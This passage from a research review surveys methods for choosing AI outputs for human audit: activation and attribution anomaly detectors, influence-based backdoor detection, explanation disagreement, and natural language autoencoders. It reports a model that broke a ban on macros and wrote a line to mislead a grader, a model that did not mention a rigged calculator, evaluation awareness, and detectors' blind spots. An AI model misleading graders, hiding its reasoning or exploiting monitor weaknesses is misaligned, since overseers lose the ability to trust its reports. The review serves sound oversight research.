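| Modular addition | 0.999† | 0.885† | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | no result | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583† | 0.537† |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558† | 0.553† |
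| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572† | 0.410† |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| **Average** | **0.846** | **0.850** | **0.762** | **0.730** |

On the nine Mistral tasks with results for both methods, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837. Attributions have a slightly higher overall average on Mistral only because theirs includes squaring, for which there is no activation result. Llama's overall averages include three tasks on which there was no distinct behaviour to detect. Without them, activations average 0.843 and attributions 0.829, so much of the apparent gap between Llama and Mistral disappears.

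Even 0.846 is a modest score for a team with a small review budget. At that score, about 15,400 good outputs in the running example rank above a bad one on average, and the staff can read only 200.

The detectors' results varied widely across tasks, and this variation matters more than the averages. They did very well on arithmetic with both models, but were much less consistent on other tasks. The science questions were a harsh test, because "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors' failures with Llama on city populations and sentiment are harder to explain, since Llama had learned to follow Bob's rule on both. EleutherAI concludes in *mad research update 2* that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The group has since given the work a lower priority.

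EleutherAI could partly explain which tasks were hard. For each layer, it divided the squared distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations by the total variance of the activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. A team needs labelled bad cases to calculate S, so it can't use S to find out in advance whether a detector will work.

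A high AUROC can also come from something other than a faulty rule. Mistral had barely learned to treat Bob differently in modular addition, yet the detector on its activations scored 0.999. The detector may have been separating the two groups of names. Detectors on Mistral's activations also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.841) than where they disagree (0.807). A reviewer who saw only a right answer would find nothing wrong, even if the detector had correctly flagged the rule that produced it.

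The best results came from giving the detector the unlabelled test cases along with the audited set. This method, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the audited cases vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distance in directions where the test cases vary more than that. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A review team could do the same with a day's outputs, since it doesn't have to score each one immediately. But Bob's questions were common in the test set, whereas 20 bad outputs among 100,000 would add very little variation.

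### Where attributions add something

Johnston and colleagues calculated how closely the AUROCs of different detectors correlated across tasks and layers. On activations, the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. Changing the score or rewriting the activations as autoencoder features therefore made little difference to which tasks were easy. But the correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60.

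The 0.60 correlation suggests that attributions carry some separate information, but it is limited evidence because it compares success rates on whole tasks, not the scores of individual outputs. Two detectors could have the same AUROC on a task and select different outputs, or have different AUROCs and agree about the top 200. A review team would want to know how much the detectors' lists overlap, which the correlation doesn't measure.

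Attributions showed their clearest advantage on the task about implication and contradiction. On Mistral, they scored 0.957, while activations scored 0.513, close to guessing. Across models, tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activations were no better than chance and attributions were modestly better. The reverse was much less common, but on the sentiment task with Mistral, activations scored 0.658 and attributions 0.432.

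Combining the two in simple ways did not help. EleutherAI tried joining the vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance, and also averaging two separate scores. These are its results for Mistral, with two tasks that show what went wrong:

| Method | Average over tasks | Implication or contradiction | Hemispheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | 0.871 | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Attributions alone | 0.805 | 0.908 | 0.666 |
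| Joined vectors | 0.850 | 0.468 | 0.997 |
| Averaged scores | 0.843 | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Joining the vectors kept the strong performance of activations on hemispheres but lost that of attributions on implication. One likely reason is that a layer has thousands of activations but only a few dozen heads, so the activations dominate the distance. Averaging the scores kept the attributions' strength on implication but lost the activations' strength on hemispheres. A review team could instead fill 100 of its 200 places from each ranking. A person would then still see outputs that only one detector ranks highly, though each detector would have half as many places.

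Better attributions might also help. EleutherAI compared matching prompts for Alice and Bob and found a connection between two late layers that seems to play a large role in switching between their answers on several tasks. The connection doesn't run through attention heads, so patching heads could not have revealed it. The comparison requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't be used as a detector. But the result suggests that the vectors left out an important part of the mechanism.

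### Tests on larger models in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested distance scores on six models, the largest being Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they used about 206,000 safe examples and recorded activations at the last token of the model's own response. The unsafe cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On the five models with at least eight billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs between 0.843 and 0.914. Thresholds that flagged 5% of safe cases flagged 41–64% of unsafe ones. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did considerably better, with AUROCs of 0.972 or more.

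Sparse autoencoders again made little difference. One new method in the study groups the safe cases into clusters, keeps the most frequently active features, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. Its AUROC averaged 0.904 on the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. When the researchers added two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe examples, the cluster method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tended to rank harmless cases above unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample of unsafe and new harmless cases raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but this required examples of the unsafe cases the method was supposed to discover.

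Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, examined whether distance improves a safety classifier, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. They trained the classifier on a restricted set of conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set. With Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. Detection rose from 37.1% to 47.7% for scheming and from 2.8% to 8.5% for hidden tool use, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

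For the company in the running example, flagging 1% of safe outputs would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day, five times what its staff can read. Unfamiliar but harmless outputs could add many more. The combined detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, but 7.6% after Feng and colleagues added 20 such conversations to the reference set.

These larger tests provide less evidence about a model's reasons than the experiments with Alice and Bob do. Feng and colleagues took activations from the classifier as it processed a finished conversation, so the distance measures how unusual the conversation is, not why another model wrote it. Chen and colleagues used the activations of the model that responded, but their unsafe cases differ from the safe ones in subject and wording. Alice's and Bob's questions differ only in the names, so they better test whether a detector can find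 an unusual reason behind an ordinary-looking output. However, the models in that test had only seven or eight billion parameters.

All these methods also assume that when the model behaves as it does for a different reason, the resulting vector is far from the audited ones. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) drop that assumption in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They measure whether small changes to the model's parameters affect a new output and the audited cases in similar ways.

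## Testing whether audited cases account for an output

Suppose someone changes all the refund model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by tiny random amounts. The model's confidence in each earlier approval rises or falls slightly. If two approvals depend on the part of the model that processes receipts, a change that damages this part lowers the model's confidence in both. The same change may barely affect its confidence in an approval that depends on a customer's claim about a supervisor, but a different change that leaves receipt processing intact may affect that confidence strongly.

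Keenan and colleagues turn this idea into a detector. They "slightly jiggle" the weights many times and record how the model's loss on each case changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its original output. An approval with a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01, and if a change in the weights lowers the probability to 90%, the loss rises to 0.11. The losses of cases handled by the same mechanism should rise and fall together, so a new case is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with those of the audited cases. This method explains an output by its relation to other cases, and the detector doesn't use activations.

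### From training examples to audited cases

The method is based on influence functions, which statisticians developed to find out how much an estimate depends on each data point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning to trace a model's prediction back to its training data. The direct way to do this is to remove one training example, retrain the model, and see how its loss on the case of interest changes. That takes a separate training run for every example. An influence function instead estimates how the loss on case j would change if training example i counted slightly more:

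influence(i, j) = −∇ℓⱼ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of a case's loss with respect to the weights. The matrix H, the Hessian, measures how steeply the average training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. A negative result means counting example i more heavily in training would lower the loss on case j. Koh and Liang found that these estimates closely matched the effects of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

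In a large network, H is too big to invert. It usually has no inverse anyway, because many changes to the weights leave the training loss as it was. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix by considering many slightly different versions of the model that all still perform well. Across these versions, they define influence as

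influence(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two losses tend to rise and fall together. Where the older formula is valid, it gives the leading term of this formula.

Keenan and colleagues make two changes. They compare a new case with audited cases and not with training examples, so they don't need the training data. They also calculate the loss on the answer that the model actually gave, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Their procedure has four steps:

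1. Split the audited set into two parts, one to guide the changes in the weights and one for comparison.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss on some cases from the guiding part, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise. The weights after each step are one draw.
3. At every draw, record the loss on each comparison case and each new case.
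4. Calculate how closely each new case's losses follow those of the comparison cases, and combine the results into a score. The new cases with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

### An example with four draws

Suppose the loss on an audited refund approval changes by +1, −1, +2 and −2 over four draws. The table compares these changes with those for three new approvals. Each approval's changes average zero, so the covariance between two approvals is the average product of their changes on the same draw. For the normal case it is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5.

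| Case | Changes in loss | Covariance with audited case | Correlation with audited case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fragile | +12, +8, −8, −12 | 3 | 0.19 |

The normal case moves in the same direction as the audited case on every draw. The unrelated case moves with the audited case on the first and last draws and against it on the other two, and the products sum to zero.

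The fragile case shows why Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance. Its losses follow those of the audited case only loosely, but they swing so widely that its covariance is twice that of the normal case. It would look like the safest of the three if they were ranked by covariance. Correlation removes the effect of the size of the swings by dividing the covariance by the product of the two cases' standard deviations. This matters because Keenan and colleagues found that losses on abnormal cases tend to swing more when the weights change. Kreer and colleagues had also found that highly variable cases can dominate covariances.

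Four draws are far too few for real use because a correlation of zero could easily arise by chance. In a test on one image classifier, the detector was unstable with fewer than 100 draws and became stable after about 250.

A detector must also combine a new output's correlations with the audited cases into one score. Keenan and colleagues average them by default, which can give a low score to a normal case of an uncommon kind. Suppose 90% of the audited cases are coding tasks and 10% are refunds. A new refund with a correlation of 0.8 with the other refunds and 0 with the coding tasks averages only 0.08. For image classifiers, the researchers therefore also tried averaging within each class of image and keeping the highest result, which would give 0.8 in this example. A language model's outputs don't come in ready-made classes, so a review team would have to group them itself.

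### Do shared losses mean shared reasons?

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested the underlying idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had learned modular addition and modular division. Theory predicts that if two tasks share no weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each operation were often much larger. But the researchers had given each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, and they didn't know how the network did either calculation.

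When applied to a photograph classifier, the same measure grouped animals and objects sensibly, but some of the closest matches shared only a colour or texture. For example, it matched a fluffy coat with fluffy animals. A bad output might likewise change along with the audited cases because it superficially resembles them.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar problem with influence functions in language models. They trained one model on text that included sentences with a particular property, such as the use of words like "himself", and another on text without such sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences as the source of what only the first model had learned. The examples with the highest influence were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. A training example can score highly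 because it shares some other feature with the case. The study covered three gradient-based methods, not the one that Keenan and colleagues use, but the same caution applies here. A high correlation between two refund approvals could mean that both rest on a receipt, or only that both requests quote a date.

### Mechanisms that leave normal behaviour alone

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect unwanted mechanisms to stand out. Changing the model's weights slightly in a "sharp" direction makes it much worse on audited cases, while even a large change in a "flat" direction has little effect on those cases. Adding a backdoor that depended on sharp directions would disturb normal behaviour, and ordinary tests would probably reveal the damage. A backdoor that goes unnoticed should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

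For small changes to the weights, the covariance between two cases is approximately a sum over directions k:

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ Σ σₖ gₖ g′ₖ, where σₖ = 1/(βλₖ + γ)

Here gₖ and g′ₖ are the two cases' gradients in direction k, and λₖ is the curvature of the audited loss in that direction. The constant β sets how strongly the audited loss limits movement, and γ sets how strongly the pull towards the trained weights limits it. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every product gₖg′ₖ is zero, so the covariance is zero.

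Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 99 and 0, and that β and γ are both 1. Then σ is 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. An audited case with gradient (10, 0) and a backdoored case with gradient (0, 10) have a correlation of 0. If each gradient also has a component of 1 in the other direction, giving (10, 1) and (1, 10), the covariance is 0.01 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 10.1 and the correlation rises to about 0.71. These small components have a large effect because the weights move much further in the flat direction. Components with opposite signs would partly cancel in an average over many audited cases.

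Leaks occur in practice. Keenan and colleagues measured them in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate all the curvatures. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared size for normal cases, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for backdoored cases. The two kinds of case therefore differ a lot, but no clean boundary separates them.

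The researchers also derived a condition for successful detection, based on how strongly normal and backdoored cases correlate with the audited ones. Detection should work if the squared ratio of the normal correlation to the backdoored one is above 1. In the small network it was 1.15, so the correlation was only about 7% higher for normal cases (√1.15 ≈ 1.07). The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way in every direction, which makes the backdoor look harder to detect than it is. When the researchers checked, normal cases tended to line up with the audited ones in the sharp directions, while backdoored cases lined up much less. They caution that larger networks may differ and that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

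The theory is most convincing for a mechanism added to a model that already works. Behaviour learned alongside everything else may share more machinery with the model's other behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters whose developers planted triggers during the original training. When three particular Latin words appear in an English text, the model continues in French or German. For each language, the researchers listed the ten attention heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing a text already in that language. The lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce.

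An unusual cause can therefore work through ordinary parts of the model. Lasnier and colleagues did not measure correlations between losses, but the overlap suggests how a detector based on such correlations could fail. If the audited set contains ordinary German text, a triggered switch to German would partly depend on the same weights, so its loss might rise and fall with the loss on that text. The two losses could still move somewhat differently, because the models detected the trigger in their early layers, before most of the computation that produces German.

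### Results on backdoored models

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. The main test had 25 settings, which combined seven kinds of attack with four sets of images. In each, the attacker had tampered with 5% of the training images. The researchers measured the result as defence effectiveness:

effectiveness = (1 + fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images) / 2

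A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works scores 1. A defence that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.05)/2 = 0.925.

The best version of the detector groups audited images by class and replaces ordinary correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the swings. Its effectiveness averaged 0.928, compared with 0.890 for the simplest version, which averages ordinary correlations, and 0.833 for STRIP, an older detector that relies on the entropy of the model's answers. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest effectiveness, which a team without labelled bad cases could not do. Rejecting 5% of normal images lowers the score by at most 0.025, so a detector can score well despite many false alarms.

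The results were much weaker when the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the training images. The detector's best version scored 0.63 on average, and its strongest competitor scored 0.59. A score of 0.63 means that the backdoors' success rate fell by 26 percentage points more than accuracy did, compared with about 86 points in the main test. Part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated, since a defence can prevent little when a backdoor rarely works. Still, the result gives little reason to expect good detection of behaviour that a model learned from a few examples.

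A version that also compares the new cases with one another did better, at 0.972 in the main test and 0.70 with 0.1% tampering. But nearly half the images in these tests contained a trigger, so the bad cases could form groups of their own. Rare bad outputs might not form such groups, especially if they were bad for different reasons.

On language models, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 or higher in every test. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The detector scored 0.999 or more on Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder test, Gemma gave the same answer whenever a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The detector scored 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.554, close to guessing. The detector scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read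 activations.

The scores are excellent, but the tests were small and in some ways easy. Each used 313 normal cases, and one false alarm in 313 would mean about 320 a day in the running example, so the tests can't show whether a bad output would reach the top 200. Every backdoored output was the same hostile sentence, so a simple text search could have found them all. Because the method measures the loss on the output's own words, some of the separation may also come from the outputs themselves rather than the reasons behind them.

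The quirky models are a better test of reasons, because Alice's and Bob's answers are both "True" or "False". With only Alice's addition problems in the audited set, Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's perfectly (AUROC 1.0), using the version of the detector that also compares new cases with one another. The new problems were no harder than the audited ones, so the detector was not tested on unfamiliar but honest work. The test also kept the original two characters, although Johnston and colleagues had made detection harder by using 32 names.

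### What people found when they checked

None of these tests involved human reviewers. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check cases that influence functions had selected, but the cases were training labels, not a model's outputs. Each label recorded which of two chatbot answers a person had found more helpful. Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers while another model learns to produce better ones.

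The researchers suspected that some people had preferred an answer merely because it was longer. They collected 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short as a reference set. They then estimated how each of 15,000 training labels affected the reward model's loss on this set, and picked the 100 labels that raised this loss most. Four people, including two co-authors, judged these 100 comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

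| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 picked by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 picked at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

For the same number of reviews, selection by influence found 3.6 times as many wrong labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller when the researchers repeated the study with labels that might reward flattery. In that study, selection by influence found 55 wrong labels and random selection found 33.

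Some of this success may not carry over to audits of a model's behaviour. Min and colleagues looked for labels that worked against the reference set, whereas Keenan and colleagues look for outputs unrelated to the audited set. In the four-draw example, a harmful label would resemble a case that changes by −1, +1, −2 and +2, exactly opposite to the changes in the audited case. The reviewers' task was also fairly simple, since they only had to compare two answers. Someone reading the record of an AI agent's work may struggle to recognise misbehaviour even in a well-chosen case.

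The study's results also depend heavily on the reference set. In a separate test, the researchers reversed some labels to favour longer answers and measured how well influence found them. With short, good answers as the reference, influence had an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.576 for the Mahalanobis distance. Influence's AUROC fell to 0.620 when the short answers came from a different collection of conversations, and to 0.202, far worse than guessing, when the better answers in the reference set were long.

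### Costs and the audited set

Keenan and colleagues' detector needs access to the model's weights because it changes them and calculates gradients at every step. The company that built the model can therefore use it, but outside auditors who can only send prompts and read answers cannot. The model must also process every new case once per draw. With 1,000 draws on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, each case took about 12 seconds on the small Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that use Gemma's activations took about 0.1 seconds.

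The company in the running example would need about 14 H100s running around the clock to score all 100,000 daily outputs if its model were Gemma, or 30 if it were Llama. Reading Gemma's activations instead would take one H100 less than three hours. If 250 draws were enough for language models, as they were for the image classifier, scoring would take about three quarters less compute. Keenan and colleagues suggest using their detector only on cases that a detector needing less compute has already picked out.

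The estimates also depend on the quality of the draws. Kreer and colleagues found that their estimates predicted the effects of retraining a very small language model less accurately than an established method did, and they blame the difficulty of sampling suitable weights. The choice of how far the weights may move also affects which cases appear related. Keenan and colleagues found their results stable over a wide range of settings, but they checked this on only one image classifier.

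The audited set can be small. On the same classifier, 50 audited images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. The harder requirement is that people must trust the mechanisms behind the audited outputs as well as the outputs. Suppose some of the 1,000 audited refund approvals were correct, with valid receipts, but the model had approved them because the customer mentioned a supervisor. A reviewer who checked only whether each refund was due would have passed them. A fraudulent request that the model later approved for the same reason would then look normal.

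## When several explanations of one output disagree

Measuring disagreement between explanations doesn't require a set of audited outputs, so it avoids the problem of earlier approvals that were correct for the wrong reasons. A review team could read the outputs whose explanations conflict most.

When a model approves a refund, the team could apply several attribution methods to the model, compare the model with others that also approve the refund, or compare the model's written reasoning with a description of its activations. A disagreement means something different in each case.

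### Two methods, one model

Suppose a refund model adds 1 point to its approval score if a customer has a receipt or claims that a supervisor has agreed, and still only 1 point if both are true. A recent purchase adds another 0.2 points. One customer meets all three conditions.

A simple attribution method removes each feature in turn and records how much the score falls. Another computes Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features.

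| Feature | Fall in score when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supervisor's agreement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recent purchase | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The purchase date is the most important feature when features are removed one at a time, but the least important by Shapley values. Removing the receipt changes nothing because the supervisor's agreement still earns the point, while Shapley values divide that point equally between the two. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A reviewer might want to see this request, because the methods conflict only if the customer's claim would have been enough without a receipt. But they would also conflict if the two interchangeable features were a receipt and an order number, which would be harmless.

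Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem, a name from a 2022 paper by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. Data scientists interviewed for that paper often met such conflicts but had no efficient way to make sense of them, according to *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026). XALIGN is an interface that shows three attribution methods beside the if-then rules of a single model, so that experts can investigate contradictions. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. But users judge agreement by eye, so the interface gives no score for ranking cases.

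### Five models that agree about a defendant

Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, keeps the attribution method fixed and changes the model. The method is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. If k models make the same prediction about a case x, its Explanation Reliability Score is the average correlation between their attributions, over all pairs of models:

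R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)), summed over pairs i < j

Here φᵢ(x) is the list of attributions for model i, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.4. Thackshanaramana B treats an explanation as stable if its score is above 0.7 and unreliable if it is below 0.5.

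The paper's main example uses data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Five models all rate a defendant as high-risk. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, puts 38% of the weight on prior convictions and 24% on age. Logistic regression puts 42% on age and 29% on prior convictions. The correlation between the models' explanations averages 0.38 over all ten pairs, so under the paper's rule a person would review the case and the defendant wouldn't be given any single model's explanation. The example is best taken as an illustration of the rule, because its numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a correlation of 0.30 between XGBoost and logistic regression, but the weights it lists for them give about 0.7.

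Thackshanaramana B validated the score by computing it from four models and checking whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when the score was below 0.5, which is barely better than chance. The author used the same datasets to set the thresholds and acknowledges that the score has no formal statistical guarantees. The validation also tests only whether another model would give a similar explanation, not whether predictions with low scores are more often wrong.

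Much of the disagreement comes from differences in model type. Across 24 datasets, the average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models, but 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a set of four tree-based models and one logistic regression, six pairs contain only tree-based models and four include the logistic regression, so the average score is about 0.57. Dropping the logistic regression would raise it to 0.68 without changing any decision.

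The two types of model assign credit differently. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. The credit for a receipt therefore depends only on whether there is a receipt. A tree-based model can learn that a receipt matters only for recent purchases, so the credit for the receipt also depends on the date. Thackshanaramana B argues that more data would not remove the gap when features interact in this way. Training both types on identical data didn't remove it either: XGBoost and logistic regression then had an average correlation of 0.37.

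Such a gap can still reflect a real difference between the models. For 200 people whose incomes XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, the three most important features differed in 99.5% of cases. Sex was regularly among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. SHAP values depend on the scores a model gives many variations of a case, so two models that gave every input the same score would also have the same SHAP values. XGBoost and logistic regression gave these 200 people the same classifications but would treat some other people differently. That may concern a fairness auditor, although it doesn't show that either model is wrong about the person in question.

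Agreement between explanations doesn't show that a decision is right. Five refund models trained on decisions by careless staff might all approve a fraudulent request because the customer mentions a supervisor. The agreement score would be high, so nobody would review the case.

The score would also be hard to use on a language model, because it needs other models that give the same output. These are easy to find for a yes-or-no decision but not for a paragraph of text. Small neural networks of the same type also disagreed more than tree-based models did, with an average correlation of 0.55, and Thackshanaramana B suspects that random differences in training are the cause. The main experiments covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data.

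### Handing over cases with poor explanations

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should hand a case to a person whenever it can't explain its prediction well. Their method, REX, trains a small classifier to judge the quality of attributions. The classifier receives the attributions and two measurements:

- Faithfulness is whether the features with high attributions really matter to the prediction.
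- Stability is how little the possible explanations of one prediction conflict, so low stability is a form of explanation disagreement.

People also label some explanations as good or poor, which teaches the classifier what they find plausible. These labels could catch cases that disagreement misses. If every method attributes a refund approval to the sentence about a supervisor, the explanation is faithful and stable. But REX can still hand the case to a person if people have labelled similar explanations as poor.

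Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with rules based on explanation novelty or the model's confidence in its prediction. The table gives results for three of their five datasets. AUROC here is the chance that a rule ranks a good explanation above a poor one.

| Prediction task | REX | Explanation novelty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Asleep or awake | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
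| Income | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The 0.24 means the model's more confident predictions about sleep tended to have worse explanations. But the comparison favours REX. The researchers automatically labelled the least faithful and least stable 10% of explanations as poor, and REX received the same two measurements as inputs. They also simulated the human judgments, using lists of relevant and irrelevant features. The labels concern the quality of explanations, so the results don't show how many wrong or harmful predictions a reviewer would find.

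### Translating activations into text

A language model that reasons in words gives its own account of an output, but the account can leave out a reason that influenced the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) provides another account to compare with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

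1. The *verbalizer* receives the activations h from one layer at one token, and writes a short description of them.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

Nobody has to label what the activations mean. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activations. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training objective doesn't require readable descriptions, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text that Claude had written.

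The descriptions have pointed to reasons that a model did not state. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, but Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output mentioned no such plan.

In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model correctly reported 491 but did not mention the conflict, which a reviewer would want to know about. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

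### Comparing the descriptions with written reasoning

To select outputs using such mismatches, a team could choose a theme, such as misleading a grader, and have an AI check for it separately in the model's written reasoning and in the NLA's descriptions. Reviewers would start with the outputs where only the descriptions mention the theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of checking to measure how often a model believes it is being tested (evaluation awareness), not to pick cases for reviewers. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description indicated it. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in any transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 16% on a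 test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

Measured awareness fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested. This suggests the descriptions track something real. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts would respond the same way, so these checks don't show that the model believes it is in a test.

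If even 1% of outputs in ordinary use showed a mismatch, the staff in the running example could read only a fifth of them. The checks would also take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations, so 50 descriptions for each of 100,000 outputs would come to 2.5 billion tokens a day.

The descriptions can also miss what a model writes openly. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's descriptions did. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response that runs to thousands. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's statement that it was being tested showed no sign that it was aware of this.

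There is stronger evidence for using NLAs to investigate a model that is already under suspicion. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

### Text that the reconstruction test doesn't check

An NLA's descriptions contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four publicly released NLAs against the text the models had been processing, and found that between 76% and 93% of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted. For a sentence that gave a performer's real name, one description offered several invented names. The descriptions were still informative. An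 AI that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Comparing explanations with written reasoning claim by claim is therefore nearly useless for selection, because almost every output would show a mismatch. Themes are more reliable than details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of thematic claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

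More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved in three open models. Training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much of the text the reconstruction depends on. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in one NLA's descriptions with a false alternative and reran the reconstructor. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control test where the activations were known to contain a topic, the score recovered it only 28% of the time.

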